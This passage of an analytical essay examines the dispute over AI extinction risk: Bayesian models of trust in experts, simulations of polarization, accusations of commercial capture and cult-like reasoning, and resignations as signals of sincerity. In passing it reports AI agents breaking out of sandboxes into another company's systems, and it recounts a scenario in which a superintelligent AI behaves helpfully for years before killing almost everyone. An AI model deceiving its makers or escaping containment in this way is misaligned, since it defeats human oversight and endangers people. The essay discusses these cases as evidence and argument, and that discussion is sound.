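| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 44% |

If a listener fully trusts an expert, five warnings are enough to convince her that the danger is real. If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that he is captured, her credence in the danger never exceeds 1.7%, and it starts to fall after the second warning. Even if the danger is real, a truth-seeker would give ten warnings in a row only 11% of the time, while a captured speaker would do so 35% of the time. So the longer the expert goes without reporting anything reassuring, the more she suspects that he is captured.

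Warnings from different experts can overcome the same suspicion, but only if she thinks it applies to each expert separately. If she believes they all belong to one circle, so that either all of them are captured or none is, the ten have no more effect than one expert warning her ten times, and she ends at 1.3%. Accusing a whole group of being a cult or serving an industry therefore reduces what a listener can learn much more than equally strong doubts about its members one by one.

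Agreement between independent sources can also restore trust in them. In Bovens and Hartmann's original model, a listener might give a claim a 1% chance of being true and each source a 50% chance of being reliable, with unreliable sources affirming the claim half the time. After the first source affirms the claim, her trust in that source drops to 2%. If five other sources confirm the claim, her trust in the first source rises to 59%. Jens Koed Madsen and colleagues tested this pattern on people, who trusted a source less after it reported something unlikely, and more as further reports agreed with it. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources came from the same school of thought.

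### How an honest community can split

Mutual distrust can also build up among honest people over many exchanges. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) simulates groups of 2 to 20 scientists choosing between two actions. The scientists all know that the first action succeeds half the time and that the second is either better or worse by a certain amount. The second is actually better, but each scientist starts with a random credence that it is. In every round, those with a credence above 50% try the second action a fixed number of times, and everyone sees all the results. The others stay with the first action, which produces no new information.

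The scientists never lie, but they trust each other less the more they disagree. Suppose Jill hears a result E from Ian, and their credences differ by d. She takes the probability that he really got this result to be

1 − min(1, m·d) · (1 − P(E)),

where P(E) is how probable she thought the result beforehand and m sets how fast distrust grows with disagreement. If they agree, she accepts the result completely. If m·d reaches 1, the formula gives P(E), so his report has no effect on her. In between, she averages the credence she would have if the result were real and the one she would have if it were not, weighted by this probability. (This method is known as Jeffrey's rule.)

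When O'Connor and Weatherall removed distrust by setting m to zero, every run ended in agreement, usually on the better action. Across all the settings they tried, with and without distrust, 50% of runs ended in a lasting split, 40% in agreement on the better action and 10% in agreement on the worse one. They caution against reading much into these percentages, which depend on the range of settings. But higher values of m produced more splits and left more scientists believing that the worse action was better.

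In one example, two scientists have credences of 0.6 and 0.3 in the true claim that one action is better than another. The first tries the better action, gets a good result and moves to 0.88. The second sees the same result but discounts it, and moves only to 0.45. Both have moved toward the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second will discount the next result more heavily. A modest initial difference can thus turn into two camps, one of which no longer learns from the other. In a variant where scientists treat results from distant colleagues as evidence for the opposite conclusion, even more of them usually ended up wrong.

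Whether scientists discounted or ignored each other was critical to whether they agreed. At m = 1, nobody completely disregards anyone else, and every run eventually ended in agreement, though this took two or three times as long as without distrust. Other formulas for trust also led to agreement, except where scientists stopped listening altogether beyond a certain distance, which produced stable splits. Similarly, the sceptic with 90% suspicion learns very little from each warning, but enough independent experts would still convince her.

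O'Connor and Weatherall had a real dispute in mind, over whether Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Most physicians doubt that it can, but a minority treat patients for a chronic form. According to O'Connor and Weatherall, the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think the majority are influenced by industry. Both groups seem to want to help patients and have access to the same studies. The simulations show that such a situation can arise without bad researchers or bribery. The splits are also more surprising than those in Olsson's model because these scientists share unbiased data, while the people in Olsson's model only tell each other what they believe. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a later extension of the model, suggests that the model could be read as a changing network in which the strength of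 each link reflects trust.

### When evidence has the opposite effect

For the speakers considered so far, distrust could cancel the effect of a statement but could not reverse it, unless the speaker was usually wrong. Yet people with opposing views sometimes both become more confident after seeing the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can be consistent with Bayes' rule if people hold different background beliefs that affect what the evidence means. In one older experiment, committed Christians became more certain of their faith after reading a story that undermined it. If they expected people to produce false attacks on Christianity, such a story would not have surprised them much.

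Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, applied this idea to climate change in an experiment with 325 participants in the United States and 400 in Australia. Some participants read a text with a graphic explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The experiment also tested a quotation from a well-qualified climate scientist, which had a small effect. All participants then answered questions about warming, their trust in climate scientists and their support for free markets.

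Participants who had read the text estimated the agreement among scientists at 91% on average, compared with 57% for those who had not. The text's effect on participants' own beliefs differed by country. In Australia, it increased acceptance of human-caused warming most among supporters of free markets. Among the strongest supporters of free markets in the United States, those who had read the text accepted human-caused warming less, and trusted climate scientists less, than those who had not.

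To explain this, Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a model in which support for free markets affects both trust in climate scientists and belief in human-caused warming, and these two affect how likely a person thinks a scientific consensus is. They emphasise the model's estimate that Americans who disbelieve in human-caused warming and distrust climate scientists would still put the probability of a consensus at 0.84, compared with 0.48 for Australians with the same views. They take this to mean that these Americans expect scientists to manufacture agreement.

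Learning of a consensus should lower a person's credence in a claim only if she thinks the consensus is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Expecting untrustworthy scientists to agree whatever the truth is not enough. With the fitted American figures, learning of the consensus lowers credence in human-caused warming from 18% to 8% for a person at the free-market extreme, and trust from 28% to 7%. But this fall depends on the probability of a consensus if warming is real and the scientists are untrustworthy, which Cook and Lewandowsky expected to matter little. The fit puts that probability at only 0.04 in the United States, against 0.94 in Australia. If we change the American figure to 0.84, so that untrustworthy scientists would agree whatever the truth, the person's credence rises to 22%. Similarly, someone who thinks a company would warn of danger from AI in any case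 should ignore the warning. It should reassure her only if she thinks companies are more likely to give such warnings when there is no danger.

The experimental evidence for a backfire is fairly weak. The experiment compared people who had read the text with other people who had not, so it did not observe anyone changing their mind. The difference between the two countries in acceptance of warming narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), though the difference on a related question about humanity's share in climate trends passed it (p = 0.04). Few participants had views extreme enough for the text to backfire. Cook and Lewandowsky also cite an American study in which information about the consensus moved conservatives more than liberals, and suggest that different wording or a different measure of political views may explain the conflicting results.

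### What the models leave out

The simulations show that distrust can split a community of honest researchers, but not that it has split a real one. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), which studies a related model where scientists want to fit in with their colleagues, calls such a finding a "how-possibly" result. It mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who urged doctors to wash their hands. His odd practices may have given his peers reason to take him for a quack and discount his data. An observer at the time would have struggled to tell their distrust from sensible caution.

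The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's model also all report their results faithfully, so they have no one to be cautious about. Their paper contrasts this with the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, set up by cigarette manufacturers in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results about smoking. In a simulation by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner that includes a similarly biased agent, the other scientists do much better if they can learn to ignore him. So distrust impairs learning when everyone is honest but protects it when some people are not, and we cannot learn from O'Connor and Weatherall's model which kind of community AI research resembles.

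Unlike the simulated scientists, who judge a colleague only by how far apart their opinions are, AI experts also know something about each other's past work, employers and friends. Their distrust may therefore come before the disagreement rather than result from it. Real experts also give reasons, and a sceptic can check an argument from someone she distrusts if she is willing to read it. But the simulated scientists get new results in every round, while nobody can run repeated trials of whether AI causes human extinction. Cook and Lewandowsky's participants were members of the public who had read a short text, and researchers who have spent years on a question may respond differently.

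For the Lyme dispute, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group of researchers to review the evidence, in the hope that each side would still listen to people whose views are closer to its own. The AI Impacts survey suggests that many AI researchers hold such intermediate views. But pessimists and optimists who judge people by their employer or social circle may trust these researchers no more than they trust the other side.

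## The charge that stated views serve commercial interests

Many people in the AI risk dispute accuse the other side of commercial capture, meaning that the financial interest of a firm or funder shapes what a person says. Critics of the pessimists say that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to bring in rules that keep competitors out. Critics of the optimists say that firms and investors play down the danger because they profit when governments leave them alone.

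A critic who makes this charge bluntly is denying the speaker's sincerity. If the critic is right, the experts disagree less than they appear to, because insincere pessimists are less worried than they sound and insincere optimists are more worried.

### Accusations against pessimists

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Hinton, the best-known person giving the warning, replied on social media that his own case did not fit, since he had left Google that May to speak freely about the threat. Ng answered that he disagreed with Hinton but did not doubt his sincerity, so his accusation still applied to the companies but not to Hinton.

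According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at about the same time that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He also thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from present harms such as data theft.

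The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed a distinction from the economic historian Bruce Yandle, who wrote about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because they closed the legal competition for a day. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen's essay divides AI pessimists into sincere believers, like the Baptists, and cynics who hype the danger to win rules that hobble their rivals. Pointing to a sincere pessimist does not refute this account, because the bootleggers need the Baptists to make their case for them.

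The accusation has changed little since. In November 2025, after Anthropic warned of a cyberattack that used AI, LeCun told a worried US senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to Donald Trump, has repeatedly said that Amodei's strategy is regulatory capture, including in August 2026 on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts (Fortune, 2026). Another investor, Gavin Baker, had just told listeners that Amodei expected Anthropic to become, perhaps, the only private company in the world. Baker said he had heard this from people he trusted.

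Anthropic's business rivals and suppliers say similar things. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* quotes a leaked memo, attributed to OpenAI's chief revenue officer, that calls Anthropic's message "built on fear". It also quotes Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Nvidia sells chips to the firms that would be excluded if only Anthropic could build AI.

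The accusations grew louder in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the affair a "psy op". Musk was replying to the researcher Parker Thayer, who had noticed that AI pessimists' accounts spread Coxon's post within minutes. Thayer added that many of these pessimists get money from the same networks that fund the AI firms. Two of the main donors to AI safety work, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, are also investors in Anthropic. Both say they invested to help steer the company.

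### Self-interested or deluded

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview Fortune published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the summer's break-ins by AI agents on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He said people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning. Many of its members work on or fund AI safety. He said Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, but is "totally into it". He also called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy".

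Someone with a hidden agenda is insincere, while someone with a delusion is sincere but lacks truth-seeking or competence. Proof of sincerity does not answer a charge of delusion, because the critic has already granted it. LeCun can consistently make both charges if he has different people in mind, or if he thinks that Amodei's interests have shaped Amodei's beliefs. He seems to lean towards self-deception as the explanation. In April 2026, when Anthropic held back its model Mythos over cybersecurity concerns, he attributed the drama to "self-delusion".

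His remarks about marketing are harder to reconcile. In May he said that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity. In October he told Forlini that saying AI can kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He need not have contradicted himself, since talk of powerful products may sell while talk of extinction does not. But if warnings of extinction are terrible marketing, a wish to sell more is a poor explanation for them, and the charge of commercial motive has to rest on regulatory capture. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he told Fortune regulatory capture worries him more than extinction does.

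### Accusations against optimists

LeCun has a commercial interest too. After twelve years at Meta he founded AI Labs, which builds what he calls world models, AI for the physical world that does not centre on language. In *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, Smith (2025) reported that he was seeking that valuation before the company had launched. Heavy rules would probably cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than OpenAI. LeCun also gains when investors decide that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a dead end, because he is offering an alternative. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and Sacks and Andreessen are investors.

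Johnston (2026) makes the accusation in the most detail, in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, on the website Model Republic. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, so he is a party to the dispute. Using AI tools, he collected over 10,000 posts from X, picked out dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking the research group METR. Posts in every category increased sharply immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future, or to Andreessen's venture capital firm, which funds some of that political work.

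Johnston shows convincingly that people with money at stake spread the backlash, but less convincingly that they organised it. Either a campaign or many annoyed people acting separately would likely have produced a burst of hostile posts after a thread with over 100 million views. He picked the accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so we can't use his sample to estimate what share of all critics have industry ties. He notes that some busy critics have no known ties, and that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread the message about AI risk. Few of the accounts he describes belong to AI researchers, so while they may explain why the White House began posting against effective altruism, they don't explain why a computer scientist would put the risk near zero.

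### Who has an interest

A charge of commercial capture requires at least that the speaker have a commercial interest. That interest should also favor the stated view and, ideally, predate it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the October 2026 essay cited earlier, Alexander makes three arguments that roughly match these points. He considers three forms of the charge against the pessimists (hype, distraction from present harms, and regulatory capture) and calls all of them "clearly false".

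The pessimists who run AI companies plainly have a financial interest. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at that price according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The remaining 20% would still average about $4 billion each. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), citing the listing documents, notes that the promise is not legally binding. Even a founder who keeps the promise has reason to want a high share price, since it determines how much their causes receive.

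Altman is an odd case because he owns no shares in OpenAI, which he discussed with Vanity Fair (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*), but his standing still depends on the company. Pessimists at non-profits have a less obvious interest. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such money, perhaps $40 billion a year, depends on the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Safety researchers therefore have reason both to keep donors worried about AI and to hope that AI companies do well.

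Almost every prominent figure has some interest, so showing that a particular person has one proves little. Alexander begins with a more useful test, comparing people who have the interest with people who don't. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were mostly academics with no company affiliation, and more than half of them gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, and a list of people who left AI companies and then raised the alarm. He concludes that insiders are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders.

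The survey does not support this last comparison, since it probably under-represents staff of the leading companies and Alexander gives no separate figure for them. Some of his outsiders also have ties to the companies. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he began his campaign. Christiano, whom he lists among the people who left OpenAI, now sits on its board. Independent academics may also have got their worry from the companies, or from groups that share the companies' funders.

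His main point does not depend on the comparison, however. If extinction warnings were only a sales technique, they should be rare among people with nothing to sell, but they are common. That leaves Ng and Andreessen's version of the accusation, that the fear is sincere and some companies exploit it. Whether the companies can be defended against that charge depends on whether exploiting the fear would be profitable.

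### Which way the interest pushes

Alexander argues that the supposed plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". There is some evidence for this, as at least one OpenAI leader did not see a commercial opportunity in safety warnings. In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, its policy adviser Page Hedley proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money.

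More recent evidence is mixed. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (Globes, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman called a stock-market listing that year inadvisable, citing growing worries about safety. This delayed a share sale by a company that analysts valued at over $1 trillion, though Globes notes that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing ten weeks after Coxon's post, and after Amodei had publicly called for AI development to slow down. Its shares opened at $111.50, briefly fell below the offer price and closed on 27 November at $91.88, about 11% above it.

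The listing, which came after Alexander wrote, weakens the claim that talk of extinction is bad for business, but it doesn't show that the talk helped. Market estimates in September had run as high as about $2 trillion, well above what the company got, and nobody can observe the price it would have fetched if Amodei had kept quiet.

Regulatory capture requires a cooperative government, and Anthropic has had trouble with the current one. The Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in 2026 after it refused some contract language, and in June the administration put export controls on two of its models, as Fortune (2026) reports. Trump has called the company's people "leftwing nut jobs". These disputes were about contracts and security flaws rather than extinction, but a company that wanted this administration's help in writing its own rules would probably have tried to avoid them, though Anthropic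 might be counting on a later administration.

Whether a rule serves a company's interests also depends on the kind of rule. A licence that every developer must obtain favours established firms, which can spread the cost over more customers, while a limit on the most capable models would hold back the leaders as others caught up. Amodei's call for a slower pace at the frontier is closer to such a limit. His opposition in 2025 to a ten-year ban on state AI laws is consistent with either sincere concern or self-interest, because large firms cope more easily with fifty sets of rules than start-ups do. The text of the bills a company supports is better evidence of whether it is seeking regulatory capture than its chief executive's warnings are.

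The direction of the commercial incentive is clearer for optimists. A firm that expects regulation to cost it money gains from reassurance about AI risk, and so do its investors. Pessimists in industry gain from alarm in some ways and lose from it in others, so the evidence of commercial interest is stronger against optimists in industry.

### Which came first

A commercial interest cannot have created a belief that someone held before the interest existed. Alexander shows that Amodei joined Yudkowsky and others in a long strategy discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017 he described his job at OpenAI as mainly safety, and said he feared that companies would race each other and neglect safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine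 intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

So Amodei and Altman did not invent the danger to sell a product. But a commercial interest can sustain a belief that would otherwise have faded, and it can influence how loudly a person states it. It can also affect related beliefs. Amodei believes that AI might destroy humanity, and also that his company is right to build it. The second belief made him a billionaire, and evidence that he held the first in 2013 doesn't remove the suspicion that money influenced the second. Coxon makes a related complaint that the companies now want to go as fast as possible, and pay "lip service" to slowing down so that their staff don't leave.

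The belief and the financial interest also go together because people who expected AI to become enormously powerful were more likely than others to found or join AI companies, and so came to own shares in them. Someone who later sees alarmed people with large holdings can easily mistake the shares for the cause of the belief.

The same check is less decisive for LeCun. He was already dismissing extinction fears in 2023, so AMI Labs cannot be the source of his view. But he had worked for Meta since 2013, and Meta published the kind of open models he thought regulation would threaten, so his view is harder to separate from his employer's interest than Amodei's view in 2013. This is not evidence that he would have thought otherwise at a university, and he had been a professor for ten years before Meta hired him.

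### What a resignation proves

Anyone can claim to be sincere, so a listener may look for acts that would not be worthwhile for a pretender. The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973 for job applicants, whose degrees can reveal ability because studying is harder for less able people. Suppose a speaker must give up something worth c to perform an act. A pretender would gain g by passing as sincere, and a sincere speaker values the act at v, perhaps because she thinks lives depend on people believing her. If c is greater than g but smaller than v, only sincere speakers will perform the act.

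In practice, nobody knows g or v exactly, and the act only shifts the odds. The table uses invented figures for a listener who thinks a worried employee of an AI company is 50% likely to be insincere.

| Share of sincere employees who resign | Share of insincere employees who resign | Suspicion after a resignation | Suspicion if the employee stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 9% | 51% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 33% | 51% |
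| 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

A resignation can remove most of the listener's doubt, but only if pretenders rarely resign. Staying means almost nothing, since most sincere people keep their jobs too. In the first row, the sceptic from the earlier example, whose credence in the danger rose from 1% to 1.5% after a warning from someone she half suspected, would go to 3% if he had resigned first. (In that example a sincere speaker is also a truth-seeker, which no resignation can establish.)

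Hinton probably gave up little by retiring from Google in 2023, since he was 75 and mentioned his age as one reason for leaving. His departure is still useful evidence because it ended his commercial interest, so he has not been protecting a salary or an employer when he has spoken about extinction since then.

Kokotajlo's case is closer to Spence's model. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though Alexander says that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He may have lost nothing, because after the agreements became public that May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel shares they already owned, whether or not they had signed. This weakens the evidence only slightly, since he refused while the threat stood. Someone only pretending to hold his views would have had to think that a reputation for independence was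 worth more than $2 million. Kokotajlo's career does now depend on the subject, because he leads a non-profit that warns about AI, but he took the risk before he had that job.

Alexander says that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic. Coxon told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he left after four months with no Anthropic shares, because employees begin to own them only after six, and that he kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Neither he nor the companies have published the value of either holding, so "millions" is a guess, though a plausible one for a researcher at a company of that size.

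Coxon's timing strengthens the evidence that he was sincere. A person who wanted both the money and the attention could have waited two months, collected his first shares just before the listing, and then resigned with the same message. The OpenAI shares he kept weaken that evidence a little. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why he had kept them. He replied, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also said that he was not sure he had been right to leave and might go back. By 19 November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to the newsletter writer Zvi, though the pledge will be stronger evidence once he has carried it out. It is hard to see how he could have been trying to raise the value of his shares, because he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and the alarm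 that followed may have delayed the listing at which he could have sold.

None of this shows how common Coxon's opinion is inside the companies, because people who resign in protest are the most worried of a large staff. People who stayed provided better evidence for his claim about his colleagues. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him, and that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Johnston adds that in July, two months before the resignation, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed slowing the pace of development. Some of these people will profit if their companies do well, but a public statement that one's employer may help to kill everyone is unlikely to please it.

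### Optimists with nothing to sell

Optimists who have made a comparable sacrifice are hard to find, as we should expect, because an optimist at an AI company thinks the work is harmless and so has no reason to prove his sincerity by resigning. The nearest equivalent would be a safety researcher who gave up a well-paid job because she no longer believed in the danger, but she would not need to announce it, and newspapers would be less interested in her than in Coxon. The pessimists' longer list of resignations is therefore good evidence that the people who resigned are sincere, but it is not evidence that optimists are insincere.

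Optimists can, however, say things that go against their interests. In June 2023, LeCun predicted that large language models would be a passing fad, while Meta, his employer, was investing heavily in them. His low estimate of the danger rests partly on his doubt that these models can lead to human-level intelligence, so his argument for a view that suited Meta relied on one that did not. It is harder to give him the same credit now, because both views suit his new company, AMI Labs.

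Academics provide a cleaner test. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, for example, argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread, and they do not run an AI company. They do have a sceptical book and newsletter, and professors may have other ties, such as research grants, consulting work and students who want jobs in industry. But these ties create a weaker commercial interest than a founder's shares, and professors who worry about AI risk have most of them too.

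Alexander uses the mostly academic sample of the AI Impacts survey to show that worry does not depend on a company salary. A quarter of that sample answered 1% or less. Respondents get no individual publicity, and it is hard to see how anyone could make money from one answer among more than a thousand. If 10% from an academic with no company ties is probably a sincere answer, so is 1%. A critic who wants to discount either answer needs a reason other than commercial interest.

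## The charge that a group has stopped reasoning well

An academic who earns nothing from AI can still hold her view for a bad reason, perhaps because all her friends share it or because she has stopped noticing the evidence against it. Critics who call the AI pessimists a cult usually grant that the pessimists are sincere but deny that their belief responds to evidence. That amounts to denying that the pessimists are truth-seeking or competent. Pessimists make a similar charge when they call optimists deniers.

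Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, made the case against the pessimists in a 2023 email exchange that Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. He thought talk of extinction had lost touch with psychology, evolutionary biology, the history of technology and real AI. He said the people behind it had a "bad epistemic habit" in common with effective altruism and the rationalist community, a movement devoted to overcoming bias, and that some of them belonged to those groups too. The habit, he said, is to start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another until the conclusion is far from anything plausible. He called this an occupational hazard of a community "that distinguishes itself by raw brainpower". *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the paragraph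 and calls it harsh but close to the blogger's own view.

The word "cult" can mean that the pessimists are a small circle, that only believers join them, that members are afraid to dissent, or that no evidence could change their minds. Any of these could be true without the others.

### A small circle of like-minded people

Pinker's aside about shared membership is largely right. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls Yudkowsky the godfather of the "doomer" camp and notes that he also founded the overlapping rationalist movement. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who argued that AI safety is not a corporate plot, is a prominent rationalist. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, so when he vouches for Kokotajlo's sincerity, he is vouching for a colleague. Counting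 Yudkowsky, Alexander and Kokotajlo as three experts who came to worry independently therefore overstates how many independent judgments there are.

The science writer Philip Ball applies the charge to a wider group in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He says that AI's boosters and its doomers have more in common than people suppose, since both proclaim the technology's "awesome power". He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI. On Ball's account, journalists believe industry insiders of either kind and treat everyone else as sceptics. If he is right, a worried chief executive and a worried campaigner who agree that AI will soon be enormously powerful do not provide two independent pieces of evidence for it.

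But a shared premise may still be true, and researchers can test this one by measuring what AI systems do. The worry has also spread well beyond the circle. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 10%, though nobody knows how many respondents took their view from the circle's books. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after long careers in deep learning. The optimists have circles as well. Hanania wrote in 2023 that before he looked into the subject he already knew "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive", Pinker and Robin Hanson, and that talking to them had shifted his views quite a bit. Hanson is the economist who wrote with Cowen about honest disagreement.

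The charge of selection bias is harder to dismiss. Few people make a career of AI safety unless they already think AI is dangerous, so a poll of safety researchers partly reflects who chose the field, just as a poll of priests about God partly reflects who chose the priesthood. A researcher who finds the idea of extinction from AI absurd is unlikely to spend years studying it, so the field loses the people most likely to find flaws in its arguments.

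People who fear a technology are less likely to make a career of advancing it, so selection works in the other direction among people who build AI. Selection into the profession is therefore unlikely to explain the survey's median of 10%, although worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Not all the leading pessimists started out worried, either. Singal says that Yudkowsky used to be an optimist.

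Critics also suspect social pressure. A person whose friends, job and reputation all depend on one community puts them at risk by doubting its central belief. Pinker's remark about brainpower suggests a subtler pressure. If people in a community admire clever arguments, a member gains standing by following one to a startling conclusion, and gains little by pointing out that the world is usually messier. In the wider dispute over AI, *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's present social harms and people worried about future catastrophe. The conflict showed in the reaction to a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and collected more than 30,000 signatures. When a belief marks which group a person belongs to, giving it up can mean losing their place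 in the group as well as admitting a mistake.

The pessimists do argue with each other in public. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters want AI companies to stop, and their staff to quit, whether or not competitors do the same. Alexander would rather press for a global pause and prepare in case that fails. The newsletter writer Zvi replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that many of Alexander's arguments were poor by his own standards. This is only weak evidence against pressure to conform, because both men believe that AI might kill everyone and Zvi thinks their practical differences are smaller than they look.

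How pessimists treat outside criticism is better evidence. One of them shared *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an outsider's critique of their whole movement, and urged the others to engage with it despite strongly disagreeing with many parts of it. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum liked an attack on the pessimists' reasoning and reposted it there. This behaviour would be odd in a cult. But it doesn't show that a safety researcher could lower her estimate of the risk to 0.1% and keep her friends and her job, and evidence on that would be hard to collect.

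### Arguments that no evidence could refute

The essay he reposted was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They begin by noting that their critics expect this to destroy the world. They write that they would like to answer, but that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text that unites it. They make a more serious complaint in the title, that nothing could prove the pessimists wrong.

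In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. Years of helpful behaviour would not reassure someone who fears this particular AI, because that behaviour is part of its plan.

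A pessimist who reasons by Bayes' rule and counts a break-in by AI agents as evidence of danger must count the absence of one as evidence against it. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that today's methods lead to AI that would escape control. She thinks the probability of a serious break-in by AI agents in a given year is 0.5 if they do and 0.2 if they don't. A break-in then raises her credence to 38%, and a year without one lowers it to 14%. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, many pessimists reasonably treated the incident as evidence. But then every earlier year without such an incident should have slightly reassured them. If a pessimist would have read either outcome as a sign of danger, the charge of unfalsifiability against her is fair.

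A commenter on the reposted essay objected that its demand for empirical evidence alone was a mistake Yudkowsky had foreseen long ago. Foreseeing an objection does not answer it, but the commenter has a point, because people sometimes have to judge a danger by argument before any test is possible. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, physicists calculated whether it might set fire to the atmosphere, which they could not safely have tested. However, their calculation used well-measured physics, and the pessimists have nothing comparable for the goals of future machines. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, makes this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a string of thought experiments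 instead.

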